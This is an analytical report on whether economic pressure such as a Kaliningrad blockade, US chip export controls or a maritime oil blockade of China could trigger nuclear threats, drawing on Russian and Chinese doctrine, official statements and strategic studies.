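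Kosachev has a much stronger case than an official complaining about sanctions. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes the blockade of a state's coasts, and a navy can hardly enforce a blockade without weapons. It is less clear whether turning ships back under threat counts as the "employment" of those weapons. Russia could remove that doubt by sending a convoy and forcing the blockading navy to either fire on it or let it through.

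The hardest claim to support is that a blockade would threaten Russia's territorial integrity. A blockaded Kaliningrad would still belong to Russia, with Russian troops and a Russian governor in charge. Officials would have to show that the blockade was likely to make Russia lose the region, and Golikova's assurance about supplies suggests it would not, at least in the first weeks. She was presumably trying to calm residents, so her assurance is only modest evidence of how long the region could hold out.

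The defence ministry's allegations happen to fill these gaps. Drones would be the conventional weapons, and the supposed British aim of detaching the region would be the threat to territory. The forged transcript, which mentions Russia "completely" losing Kaliningrad, has the same effect, though its makers may have had only the peace talks in mind. Anyone who accepted the allegations could much more easily present a blockade as meeting the sovereignty clause.

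Under paragraph 10 of the doctrine, Russia also treats aggression by one member of a coalition as aggression by the whole coalition, so a blockade by Poland alone could count as an attack by NATO. Paragraph 20 leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, who doesn't have to make a legal case first. Kosachev is wrong that a blockade would engage the doctrine "directly", but a long and violent one could eventually fall within its terms.

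His mention of Crimea weakens the argument. Ukraine blew up part of the bridge that links Crimea to Russia in October 2022 and damaged it again in July 2023. In Moscow's view, those were armed attacks on a vital transport link to Russian territory. After the first, Russia fired missiles at Ukrainian cities but did not use nuclear weapons. Starchak argues that it was hard to believe a threat to a single region would bring a nuclear response, because Ukrainian troops had seized part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024 and were still fighting there when the new doctrine came out. These precedents aren't conclusive, because Russia could fight Ukraine with conventional weapons and expect to cope, whereas it might lose a conventional war with NATO in the Baltic.

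### Rutte's dismissal and Sokov's warning

At a conference in Brussels, someone asked NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, whether the risk of nuclear weapons being used against the Baltic states was now real. "No, it's not," he replied. He said he didn't take the threat "that seriously" because Putin knew he could never win against NATO. But a senior European defence official told Reuters that the threat was serious and that Russia had not threatened Europe like this since the Cold War.

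Nikolai Sokov, a nuclear analyst in Vienna and former Russian diplomat, worried that the note might mean hardliners were gaining influence in Moscow's debate over how to answer Western actions, including arms supplies, ship interceptions and intelligence flights near Kaliningrad. Rutte did not address this possibility. Sokov said Russia expected further steps, up to a blockade of the Baltic, which Europeans would regard as "just below the level of war" but Russia would regard as open war. He saw "a risk of mutual miscalculation".

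Rutte is probably right that Putin would not deliberately start a nuclear war. He also had reason to sound calm, since visible alarm would have rewarded the threat. But his argument depends on both sides knowing when a war has begun. In Sokov's scenario, European governments take a series of small steps that they consider legal and limited, and find out too late that Moscow has been judging them by their combined effect.

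The *Sparta II* attack is the best evidence for Sokov's concern. Finland's military blamed Ukraine, but Russia's defence ministry cited the attack as evidence of a European plan. If officials in Moscow believe that, Ukraine could bring Russia and NATO closer to war even if NATO did nothing. If they don't, they may be preparing an excuse. Edward Lucas, who founded the Baltic International Security Center, told Cole that he thought the Russians were laying the ground for some sort of escalation based on a purported blockade. NATO can reduce misunderstanding by explaining what its ships are doing, but that won't deter a government that already knows the accusation is false.

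In either case Russia would have many options before using nuclear weapons. It could escort its ships, fire on the vessels stopping them or carry out the conventional strikes on NATO countries that it seemed to threaten in its note. The main danger is that the fighting would spread from these steps.

### Khrushchev's letter of October 1962

Moscow had faced a real naval cordon once before, in October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy ordered the US Navy to stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. He called it a "quarantine", partly because a blockade implied war. On October 24 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy that interfering with ships in international waters was an act of aggression pushing mankind "toward the abyss of a world nuclear-missile war". He said he would not instruct Soviet captains to obey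 the American navy.

Khrushchev described a danger of nuclear war but did not say what would make him use nuclear weapons, whereas Russia did in its 2026 note. He was also defending access to an ally's island. Kaliningrad is Russian territory, which makes a threat to fight for it easier to believe. Khrushchev acted more cautiously than his letter suggested, having ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn back before he sent it.

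That supports Rutte's view that leaders in Moscow avoid a war they expect to lose. But the crisis also produced the sort of accident that worries Sokov. On October 27, American destroyers near the quarantine line dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later said that the captain thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready before other officers calmed him down. Historians still dispute this account.

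## China: how Beijing describes and answers chip controls

China has faced limits on its supply of advanced chips since 2022, and President Xi Jinping has called the country's right to develop a "red line". But its main responses have been economic, and one of them, restrictions on rare earths, won a concession from Washington. Russia, by contrast, threatened nuclear use over a blockade of Kaliningrad that had not happened.

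### How the controls work

American companies need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell restricted chips to China, and BIS normally refuses licenses for the best chips. Like the later controls on Russia, these controls reach foreign companies. In 2020 BIS extended them to any firm that used US tools or software to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

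Until 2022 the United States mostly targeted named Chinese companies like Huawei. The rule of October 7, 2022 covered all of China and aimed to restrict its ability to buy or make high-end chips, as *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023) describes. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains the logic of the controls from 2022 to 2024, which first blocked the chips, then chipmaking machines and software, and finally the components China would need to build those machines itself.

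Companies kept designing around the limits. The 2022 rule defined restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the altered chips in China. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used one of them, the H800. BIS restricted the altered chips in 2023, and Nvidia brought out a weaker one, the H20. In 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, and added 140 Chinese organizations to its Entity List of restricted buyers.

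After that the controls moved in both directions:

- In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system meant partly to stop China from getting computing power through other countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
- In spring 2025 BIS began requiring licenses for the H20 and for chip-design software. It dropped the software requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for US firms, and approved the H20 in August in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.
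- On September 29 it extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended this rule in November as part of a truce with China.
- In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a 25 percent payment. BIS began reviewing such sales case by case in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

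Former US officials objected that Washington was bargaining over national security. Beijing also learned from the bargaining that the controls were negotiable, so it had good reason to look for something to trade.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A company can use a chip without importing it. Bresnick (2026) reported in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba were training AI models on advanced American chips in data centers outside China.

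On November 16, 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict this practice. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main changes, which took effect on November 19:

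- Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a license, with an exception for many customers headquartered in the United States.
- Data centers already providing that much power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license, which takes them to February 17, 2027.
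- BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, in one data center or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of roughly 15,800. About 760 of them would reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which would total nearly three times the limit. A Chinese company can still rent enough computing power abroad to run a modest service, but it now needs an American license to train a leading model abroad.

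### From "economic coercion" to "red line"

The day after BIS released the rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for applying American law abroad. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), he promised "necessary measures" to protect China's "legitimate rights and interests". This is ordinary diplomatic language for harm to a country's interests. The complaint about long-arm jurisdiction has some merit, because the rule governs what a data center in Malaysia may sell to a Chinese customer, but Malaysia could claim a violation of its sovereignty with at least as much justification as China.

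On December 4 Guo warned against creating a "technological iron curtain". The phrase recalls the division of Europe in the Cold War, but the statement was one of the milder ones. Guo called such a curtain "unpopular", according to Dunya News' *Beijing warns against tech 'iron curtain' of export controls* (2026).

Chinese officials also speak of a "technological blockade". In April 2023, two days after Japan announced limits on exports of chipmaking equipment, Foreign Minister Qin Gang told his Japanese counterpart that a blockade would only strengthen China's determination to become self-reliant. The Chinese word, *fengsuo*, is also used for a naval blockade, but here it is a metaphor, since no foreign navy is stopping cargo bound for Chinese ports. Qin's emphasis on self-reliance suggests that Beijing was not preparing to treat the controls as an armed attack.

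Another common phrase is *qia bozi*, literally "to grab someone by the neck". Xi and other officials use it for technologies that foreigners can withhold. In 2018, after Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts, the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 such technologies, including chips and the machines that print their circuits. Kidwai's "economic strangling" uses the same image, but he was describing a condition for nuclear use to foreign visitors, while Chinese officials mostly use *qia bozi* at home to tell scientists and companies what they need to invent.

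Xi himself went further in March 2023, when he told political advisers from the business world that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, which had brought severe challenges to its development. He was accusing them of a campaign against the whole country, though he made no threat in response. He was also speaking to business people when the economy was struggling, and foreign hostility made a convenient explanation.

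Xi came closer to a threat in Lima on November 16, 2024, when he told Biden that the United States must not challenge China's four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its "development right". Chip controls aimed at slowing China's technological progress fit the fourth fairly well, at least as Beijing understands development.

On December 2, 2024, about two weeks after the meeting, BIS issued the controls on high-bandwidth memory and listed the 140 organizations. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optical equipment and ammunition. China's response to the crossing of this red line was therefore economic. This doesn't prove that every future response would be, but it is better evidence of what Xi meant than the phrase alone.

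Beijing does not call the controls an act of war or a threat to the state's existence in any of these phrases. Some of its complaints are fair. The Congressional Research Service describes one purpose of the controls as slowing China's development of competitive capabilities, so "suppression" is a loaded word for something Washington has partly acknowledged. North Korea's description of UN sanctions as a "complete economic blockade" was much less accurate.

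### "Sovereignty, security and development interests"

China's commerce ministry also responded to the November 2026 rule, in stronger terms than Guo. A spokesperson said that if the United States insisted on going its own way, China would take countermeasures to safeguard its "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

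A reader who knows China's official vocabulary could find this alarming. "Core interests" are those on which Beijing says it will not compromise, and its 2011 white paper *China's Peaceful Development* lists them:

1. State sovereignty.
2. National security.
3. Territorial integrity.
4. National reunification, which chiefly means Taiwan.
5. The political system set up by the constitution, and overall social stability.
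6. The "basic safeguards" for sustainable economic and social development.

The three parts of the commerce ministry's formula match the first, second and sixth items. An official could argue that advanced chips are a basic safeguard for development because modern economies depend on them, and that cutting them off therefore attacks a core interest.

A revision of China's National Defense Law that took effect in January 2021 added threats to "development interests" to the grounds on which the state may order national mobilization. The 2019 defense white paper had already made safeguarding "sovereignty, security and development interests" the fundamental goal of national defense. On paper, then, the armed forces are partly meant to protect the same interests that the commerce ministry promised to protect from BIS.

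This reasoning has weaknesses, however. "Basic safeguards" suggests the minimum an economy needs, but China's economy has continued to grow without Nvidia's best chips. The white paper lists core interests without saying what China would do if someone harmed one, so the list does not set nuclear thresholds. China has also pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. The commerce ministry did not use the term "core interests", which Chinese officials use most insistently about Taiwan. Xi has called Taiwan the very core of those interests.

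Beijing also uses the formula routinely. It appears among the stated purposes of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, in Article 1, and of the rules for the "unreliable entity list", under which the commerce ministry can restrict foreign companies' trade and investment in China. In February 2025 the ministry invoked the same three interests when it put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, on that list. It had been investigating the company over an alleged boycott of cotton from Xinjiang. Because Beijing invokes national sovereignty even in a dispute with a clothing company, other governments can infer very little from the phrase alone about how dangerous a dispute has become.

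The formula does give some indication of the response to expect, because the ministry uses it as the legal basis for trade restrictions. The ministry was probably warning of such restrictions, and it made them conditional on further American action. On the same day, the foreign ministry referred only to "rights and interests" in its response to the same rule. If Beijing had been trying to signal that chip controls had crossed a serious threshold, it would presumably have had both ministries use the stronger wording.

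### Chips and nuclear weapons in Chinese statements

The two ministries' published remarks on November 17 did not mention nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence about Chinese thinking, since nuclear weapons are outside a commerce ministry spokesperson's role. An argument linking chip controls to nuclear weapons would be more likely to appear in military journals, defense university textbooks or the statements of retired officers, and we can't tell from ministry briefings whether it has.

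Several Chinese statements do mention nuclear weapons in connection with the technology dispute. For example, Chinese leaders hold up "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era program that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite, as a model for overcoming foreign control of key technologies. The argument is that the country's scientists built the bomb despite Western embargoes and the withdrawal of Soviet help, so their successors can build the chips. This comparison is about industrial policy and national pride rather than nuclear use.

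In May 2020, Hu Xijin, then editor of the state-owned tabloid *Global Times*, urged China to expand its nuclear arsenal quickly to 1,000 warheads to restrain American ambitions. He was writing about American hostility in general, not about chips, and he did not call for threatening to use the weapons. The foreign ministry called the proposal his personal view.

On October 16, 2022, nine days after BIS issued its first countrywide chip rule, Xi told the Communist Party congress that China would build a strong system of "strategic deterrence", a term that includes nuclear forces. The timing is weak evidence that he was responding to the rule, because party officials draft congress reports over many months. The rule also can't have caused China's nuclear buildup, which was already under way in 2021, when satellite pictures showed China building hundreds of new missile silos. Later controls may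 have confirmed Xi's belief that China needed the buildup.

In July 2024, China suspended talks with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation, and its foreign ministry publicly blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. It did not withhold nuclear diplomacy to protest the new chip rule. On November 19, 2026, the day the rule took effect, Xi met Trump and Putin for talks that covered nuclear arms, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). This is only modest evidence that Beijing keeps chip controls separate from nuclear diplomacy, because it was a single meeting at a summit that China was hosting.

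### Rare earths and the Busan truce

China's most effective answer came from its control of minerals. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that China is the dominant refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with about 70 percent of world capacity.

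China put export controls on certain rare earths in April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States. On October 9, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates, Beijing widened them sharply. Foreign companies would need a Chinese license even for some products made outside China, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This closely copied the American method of controlling foreign goods that depend on US technology, which Beijing had objected to as long-arm jurisdiction.

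Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30 and agreed on a truce. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview quoted by Kharon that Washington would suspend the affiliates rule for a year in return for the suspension of China's rare-earth licensing. This was successful compellence, which China achieved within about a month by using an economic threat.

The two governments published no joint text, as Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* notes. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chipmakers. A year later China was still only suspending the October measures, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until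 January* (2026), so it could bring them back without starting again. The United States also kept its main limits on advanced chips, which means both sides gave up only their newest measures.

On November 9, 2026, a day before the truce was due to expire, China extended its part until January 10, 2027. The extension also covers measures against 11 American firms on the unreliable entity list and 16 on China's export control list, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). Washington also extended its suspension of the affiliates rule, Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

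BIS issued the remote-access rule a week later. The threat over rare earths had kept one American measure on hold, but it did not deter this one, which restricted another way to get the same chips. Three days after the rule came out, Xi received Trump in Shenzhen with a brief hug. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that they left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

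### Homemade, smuggled and rented chips

China has also tried to reduce its reliance on American chips. In 2014, four years before Washington began tightening its controls, it adopted a national plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. The controls added urgency to this existing drive for self-sufficiency and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

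According to Bresnick, Beijing has told data centers to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools domestically. Huawei was due to make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. In recent weeks Alibaba said it was training the next version of its Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips. Chinese factories still depend on foreign firms for the most advanced machines that print circuits.

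Smuggling fills part of the gap. Camba cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. The middle estimate is about 140,000, or 6 to 10 percent of the country's AI computing capacity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. Traders smuggle the chips using shell companies and false papers, but this doesn't show that Beijing directs the trade.

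Renting was the easiest route, and the November rule has started to close it. Dunya News reports that the new restrictions have slowed the development of some Chinese models. Companies can look for data centers that don't rely on American technology, stay below the threshold, or move the work back to China.

Beijing has also turned down some of the chips Washington offered. When the H20 went back on sale in 2025, Chinese authorities raised security concerns about it. In June 2026 they had still not approved imports of the H200, about six months after Trump cleared its sale. China has sensible reasons to refuse, since it wants to protect its own chipmakers and avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off again. But refusing weakens any claim that the controls are strangling the country, because a government that thought its survival depended on American chips would have been unlikely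 to turn them down.

### Restraint or better options?

One can read this history as evidence of restraint. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads and a leader who named development as a red line, yet when Washington crossed it, he responded by restricting gallium exports. Beijing kept talking to Trump, made its countermeasures conditional and took part in discussions about nuclear arms three days after BIS released the new rule. It could have used harsher words and actions without breaking its no-first-use pledge, such as suspending nuclear talks as it did in 2024. If its leaders see chip controls as a hard but ordinary part of great-power competition, there is no reason to expect nuclear signaling about them.

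The less flattering reading is that China had no use for a nuclear threat because its rare earth exports gave it better leverage. Restricting them hurt American manufacturers within weeks, and China could tighten or ease the restrictions, or lift them in exchange for concessions. A nuclear threat over chips would have frightened the countries that still sell China equipment, and Beijing would have struggled to explain when it would carry out the threat. North Korea, by contrast, sells almost nothing that the United States needs, so when the Security Council cut its oil imports, it had few ways to respond except with words and weapons.

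China's better options explain the record more fully than restraint does. They explain why China responded soon after American measures and was willing to suspend its responses in exchange for concessions. Restraint may well have played a part too, but it is hard to detect when a government has an easier way to get results. We would learn more about its role if the easier ways stopped working.

Camba thinks chip controls will outlast China's leverage over rare earths. Each time China uses rare earths to apply pressure, other countries have more reason to pay for their own mines and refineries, as Japan did after a dispute in 2010, and new projects could significantly reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s. Chip controls, by contrast, regain their force as each generation of chips improves on the last. His forecast may be too confident. The heavier rare earths are difficult to replace,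 and the United States still wanted the truce extended after more than a year of looking for other suppliers. Chinese chipmakers are also improving, and if they catch up, Beijing will have less reason to object to the controls. The most worrying outcome would be for China to lose its hold over minerals before it learns to make the chips.

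## China: no first use and the fear of a maritime blockade

Russia and North Korea have published conditions for using nuclear weapons, and Kidwai described Pakistan's to two visitors. Officials there who want to link economic pressure to nuclear use can look for a condition to interpret broadly. China has no such list, because it promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A Chinese official who threatened nuclear use over chip controls would have to break that promise or claim an exception to it. Foreign analysts have looked for exceptions for decades. Of the economic threats they have studied, a naval blockade of China's oil imports would test the promise most, and it would do harm much faster than chip controls.

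### The pledge from 1964 to 2025

China tested its first nuclear weapon on October 16, 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued that day, promised that China would not be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". This left no exception for invasion, defeat or a threat to the state's survival.

The wording has barely changed since. In July 2024 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs traced the policy to the 1964 declaration, and China called on the other nuclear powers to agree on a mutual no-first-use treaty. The fullest recent version is in the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025), which commits China to "no-first-use of nuclear weapons at any time and under any circumstances".

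Nobody can verify China's no-first-use pledge, because it is a promise about future behavior, and the country's growing arsenal has made American officials more doubtful of it. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) discusses the white paper alongside a US intelligence claim that China has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. The new missiles are consistent with the pledge, since a country that plans only to retaliate needs a second-strike force that can survive a first attack and strike back. But they would give a future leader who wanted to drop the pledge more ways to do so.

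### Technology restrictions in the white paper

Beijing complains about technology restrictions in several parts of the white paper. It accuses a "handful of countries" of pursuing decoupling and cutting supply chains in the name of nonproliferation. In the pages on military AI, it calls for an end to "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", and in the last chapter it opposes using export controls for decoupling. It proposes a diplomatic remedy, a UN General Assembly resolution on the peaceful use of technology that China first put forward in 2021.

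None of these passages mentions China's nuclear forces, and the section on nuclear policy doesn't mention export controls. According to that section, the weapons exist to deter other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China.

Two other passages come a little closer to linking chip controls to nuclear weapons. One promises to safeguard China's "sovereignty, security, and development interests", the phrase the commerce ministry used about chip controls, but the same sentence commits China to "striking only after being attacked". The other promises to counter any acts that threaten China's core interests, but it ends a paragraph about American missile defenses and missiles deployed near China, not chips.

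This is better evidence than the absence of nuclear weapons from the ministries' statements on chip controls, because the white paper covers both nuclear policy and export controls without connecting them.

### The 2004 missile manual

The exception to no first use that foreign analysts cite most often comes from *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a classified Chinese text named for the country's missile force, then called the Second Artillery. A committee of military educators wrote it to train the force's officers and soldiers, and the army gave it to authorized readers in 2004. Kulacki (2014), an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, translated its short section on "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold", which many American experts had read as qualifying no first use.

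The section describes what the missile force should do if a stronger enemy is bombing China's major strategic targets and China has no good way to resist. On orders from the top, it would threaten nuclear attack to make the enemy stop. It could do so in four situations:

1. The enemy threatens nuclear power plants with conventional attack.
2. The enemy threatens conventional attacks on other targets that protect many lives, such as large hydroelectric dams.
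3. The enemy threatens heavy or medium conventional attacks on the capital, other cities, or political and economic centers.
4. A conventional war keeps escalating, the strategic situation is extremely unfavorable and the nation's survival is in serious danger.

All four are military. In the third, "economic" only describes places that an enemy might bomb. The fourth is the loosest, since many things can endanger a country's survival, but it applies to a war that China is already losing, and the stated purpose of the threat is to stop an invasion. Kidwai's list for Pakistan included economic strangling as a separate item, but this one does not.

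The manual describes threats that the missile force would make through the media, visible preparations and launch exercises. Kulacki thinks these threats are a bluff. Two pages later, the manual repeats that the force will launch nuclear missiles only after an enemy nuclear attack. Kulacki also argues that Chinese strategists adopted no first use for practical reasons, because they could not imagine a situation in which starting a nuclear war would end well for China. He thinks the bluff might still work because many Americans doubt the pledge and could not be sure that Beijing would keep control of its forces in a crisis.

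Kulacki's reading is probably right, but it fits poorly with one sentence, which instructs officers to make sure that the situation "after switching to nuclear attack" favors China if threats fail. Kulacki concedes that the sentence is ambiguous and interprets it as advice to avoid threats that China might have to carry out. A reader who already distrusts the no-first-use pledge could fairly take it as a plan for first use, though one meant for a country under heavy bombardment.

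### General Zhu and the debate over ambiguity

In July 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu, a dean at China's National Defense University, told visiting journalists that if American missiles and guided weapons hit Chinese territory in a war over Taiwan, "we will have to respond with nuclear weapons". He said the Chinese were prepared to lose every city east of Xi'an and would destroy hundreds of American cities in return. Both Zhu and the foreign ministry said these were his personal views, and the foreign minister repeated the no-first-use pledge within days.

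Zhu's condition was an armed attack, but he reportedly counted China's warships and aircraft as part of its territory. Under that definition, a fight between blockading ships and a Chinese escort could meet the condition. Zhu was not in the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so his remarks show that an officer at a leading military university rejected the pledge, but they are little evidence of what the leadership would do.

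Sha Zukang, a former disarmament ambassador, called in 2021 for China to review its no-first-use policy, according to the South China Morning Post. His reasons were military, chiefly new American alliances and the American forces near China. The government responded by restating the pledge.

The political scientists Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel have studied this debate through Chinese-language sources and interviews with Chinese experts. In a 2015 article, *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, they concluded that China was unlikely to give up its strategy of retaliating only after a nuclear attack, but would allow "limited ambiguity" about no first use. The ambiguity is over whether China would use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on its nuclear weapons, which gives Washington a reason not to try such an attack.

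Cunningham and Fravel (2019), in *Dangerous Confidence?*, found that Chinese experts doubt anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, which would discourage Chinese leaders from even limited nuclear use. They describe China's operational doctrine as containing plans only for retaliatory strikes. The danger in the title is that people who are confident a war with the United States would stay conventional may not notice when it is about to turn nuclear.

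In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that Beijing would probably consider using nuclear weapons first, despite its no-first-use pledge, if a conventional defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule.

### How an oil blockade would work

In 2003 Hu Jintao, then China's leader, raised what became known as the "Malacca dilemma". Most of China's imported oil passes through the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia, where a foreign navy could stop it far from Chinese bases.

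In *No Oil for the Lamps of China?*, Collins and Murray (2008) estimated how many ships a blockade of the strait would need. About 52 tankers passed through each day carrying 11.7 million barrels of oil, 3.3 million of them bound for China. One warship could board four tankers a day, so inspecting them all would take 13 warships. Checking paperwork electronically might halve that number, but with relief ships and patrols in nearby straits, the blockade would still need at least 16 warships and four supply ships.

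The United States could manage that, but Collins and Murray think ordinary commerce would defeat the blockade:

- Traders sometimes resell a cargo 30 times while the tanker is at sea, so a ship inspected as bound for South Korea could end up in China.
- One tanker may carry oil for several countries. Seizing it would anger all of them.
- Tankers could sail around Australia, at a cost of up to 16 extra days.
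- Oil would still arrive by rail and pipeline from Russia and Kazakhstan.

They conclude that China is not fundamentally vulnerable to an oil blockade short of global war.

Mirski (2013), in *Stranglehold*, tries to solve the resale problem with a two-ring blockade. In the outer ring, warships at Malacca and other passages would inspect cargoes and issue each approved ship a digital certificate, adapted from a British system of the world wars. In the inner ring, close to China's coast, submarines, long-range aircraft and mines would enforce a zone where the United States sank merchant ships on sight. A trader who bought a cargo for China after inspection would have to sail it through that zone. Mirski expects that most owners would stop trying after a few sinkings.

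Mirski estimates that a complete cutoff of seaborne oil would have cost China about 12.6 percent of its 2011 GDP. The armed forces would be barely affected, because Beijing would give them priority for domestic oil. His blockade plan also needs at least tacit support from Russia, India and Japan. Russian support was already unlikely in 2013 and seems much less likely now.

The historians Eyck Freymann and Hugo Bromley added to these doubts at a Hoover Institution seminar, where they presented five distant blockades that Britain's navy imposed between 1770 and 1945. In each case, selling to the blockaded side became very profitable for neutral countries. By their figures, American exports to Sweden rose from $2 million in the first two months of 1914 to $24 million in the same months of 1915, and Sweden re-exported to Germany. They also found that since 2007 a growing number of Chinese scholars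 have called the Malacca threat exaggerated. Collins (2018), in *A Maritime Oil Blockade Against China*, similarly argues that the blockader's own political position could become untenable well before the blockade had its full effect.

### China's oil supply in 2026

China depends much more on foreign oil than it did when these studies were written. It imported 577 million tonnes of crude in 2025, according to Zhigu Trend, a commentary account on the Chinese news site Phoenix. That is about 11.5 million barrels a day, more than three times the figure Collins and Murray used. They found it reassuring that domestic wells supplied over 60 percent of the oil China consumed. *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again* (Russell 2026) puts imports in August 2026 at 8.93 million barrels a day and domestic output at 4.34 million. By those figures, the domestic share had fallen to about a third, and rationing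 alone could no longer make up for the loss of imports.

China's stockpiles could replace blockaded oil imports for a while. Zhigu Trend cites an estimate of about 1.4 billion barrels, or 110 to 130 days of net imports. If no tankers reached China and its refineries kept working at August's rate of 13.91 million barrels a day, the stocks would last five months. This assumes that pipelines from Russia and Kazakhstan brought in half a million barrels a day, as Mirski thought they could, and that China took about 9 million barrels a day from storage. The stocks would last about eight months if China cut refining by a quarter, and nearly two years if it cut refining by half.

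These figures are rough because China doesn't publish its stocks, some oil at the bottom of the tanks is unusable, and an enemy might bomb the tanks. A real blockade would also stop food, ore and exports. Still, Pakistan would face severe fuel shortages within weeks of a complete blockade, while China would have months to fight, negotiate or find other routes.

The war with Iran tested, in part, how China would cope with a maritime blockade. China's seaborne crude imports fell from 11.5 million barrels a day in February 2026 to 6 million in June, according to International Energy Agency figures in EconoTimes' *China’s Seaborne Crude Imports Fell About 5.5 Million Barrels a Day* (2026). Refiners processed less crude and exported less fuel, and by Russell's calculation they took only 940,000 barrels a day from storage in June. Total imports had recovered to 9.88 million barrels a day by October,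 according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China’s October Crude Oil Imports Rise to Highest Level Since March* (2026).

Part of the lost oil was Iranian crude that the US Navy was preventing from leaving the Gulf. China adjusted by buying less and using its stocks, and its state media presented the result as a success. Global Times' *China's oil market resilience boosts global energy stability* (2026) described the reserves as protection against sudden shocks. The comparison has limits, because the blockade was aimed at Iran and China could buy oil elsewhere. But a government that has advertised how well it copes with losing oil will find it harder to claim later that an oil shortage is destroying the country.

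### Would a blockade lead to nuclear use?

Collins and Murray assume that Beijing would treat "a blockade under any name as an act of war", and would see even an embargo short of war as an intolerable breach of sovereignty. They mean an embargo that warships enforce, so the assumption doesn't extend to a ban on selling goods. The assumption is reasonable, since international law treats a blockade as a use of force.

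They expect China to retaliate with conventional weapons first. It could mine the blockader's ports, fire missiles at bases in the region or attack supply ships. They list nuclear weapons last, with a "perhaps". They worry more about air strikes on refineries, which would take six months or more to repair. Such strikes would hit the mainland and threaten the economic growth on which the party's legitimacy rests.

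Mirski is less worried because he thinks fear of nuclear war would restrain both sides. He values a blockade because it works slowly and leaves time for diplomacy. Other American strategists have favored a blockade for a related reason. Hammes argues in *Offshore Control* that China's nuclear arsenal limits how the United States can fight, so he proposes closing the sea lanes instead of bombing the mainland.

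Mirski hopes China's leaders would make peace because they feared revolution or civil war more than defeat, but leaders in that position might also gamble. He leaves open whether a blockade would calm a crisis or inflame it. He wants to put China in roughly the fourth situation described in the 2004 manual, a losing war that endangers the nation.

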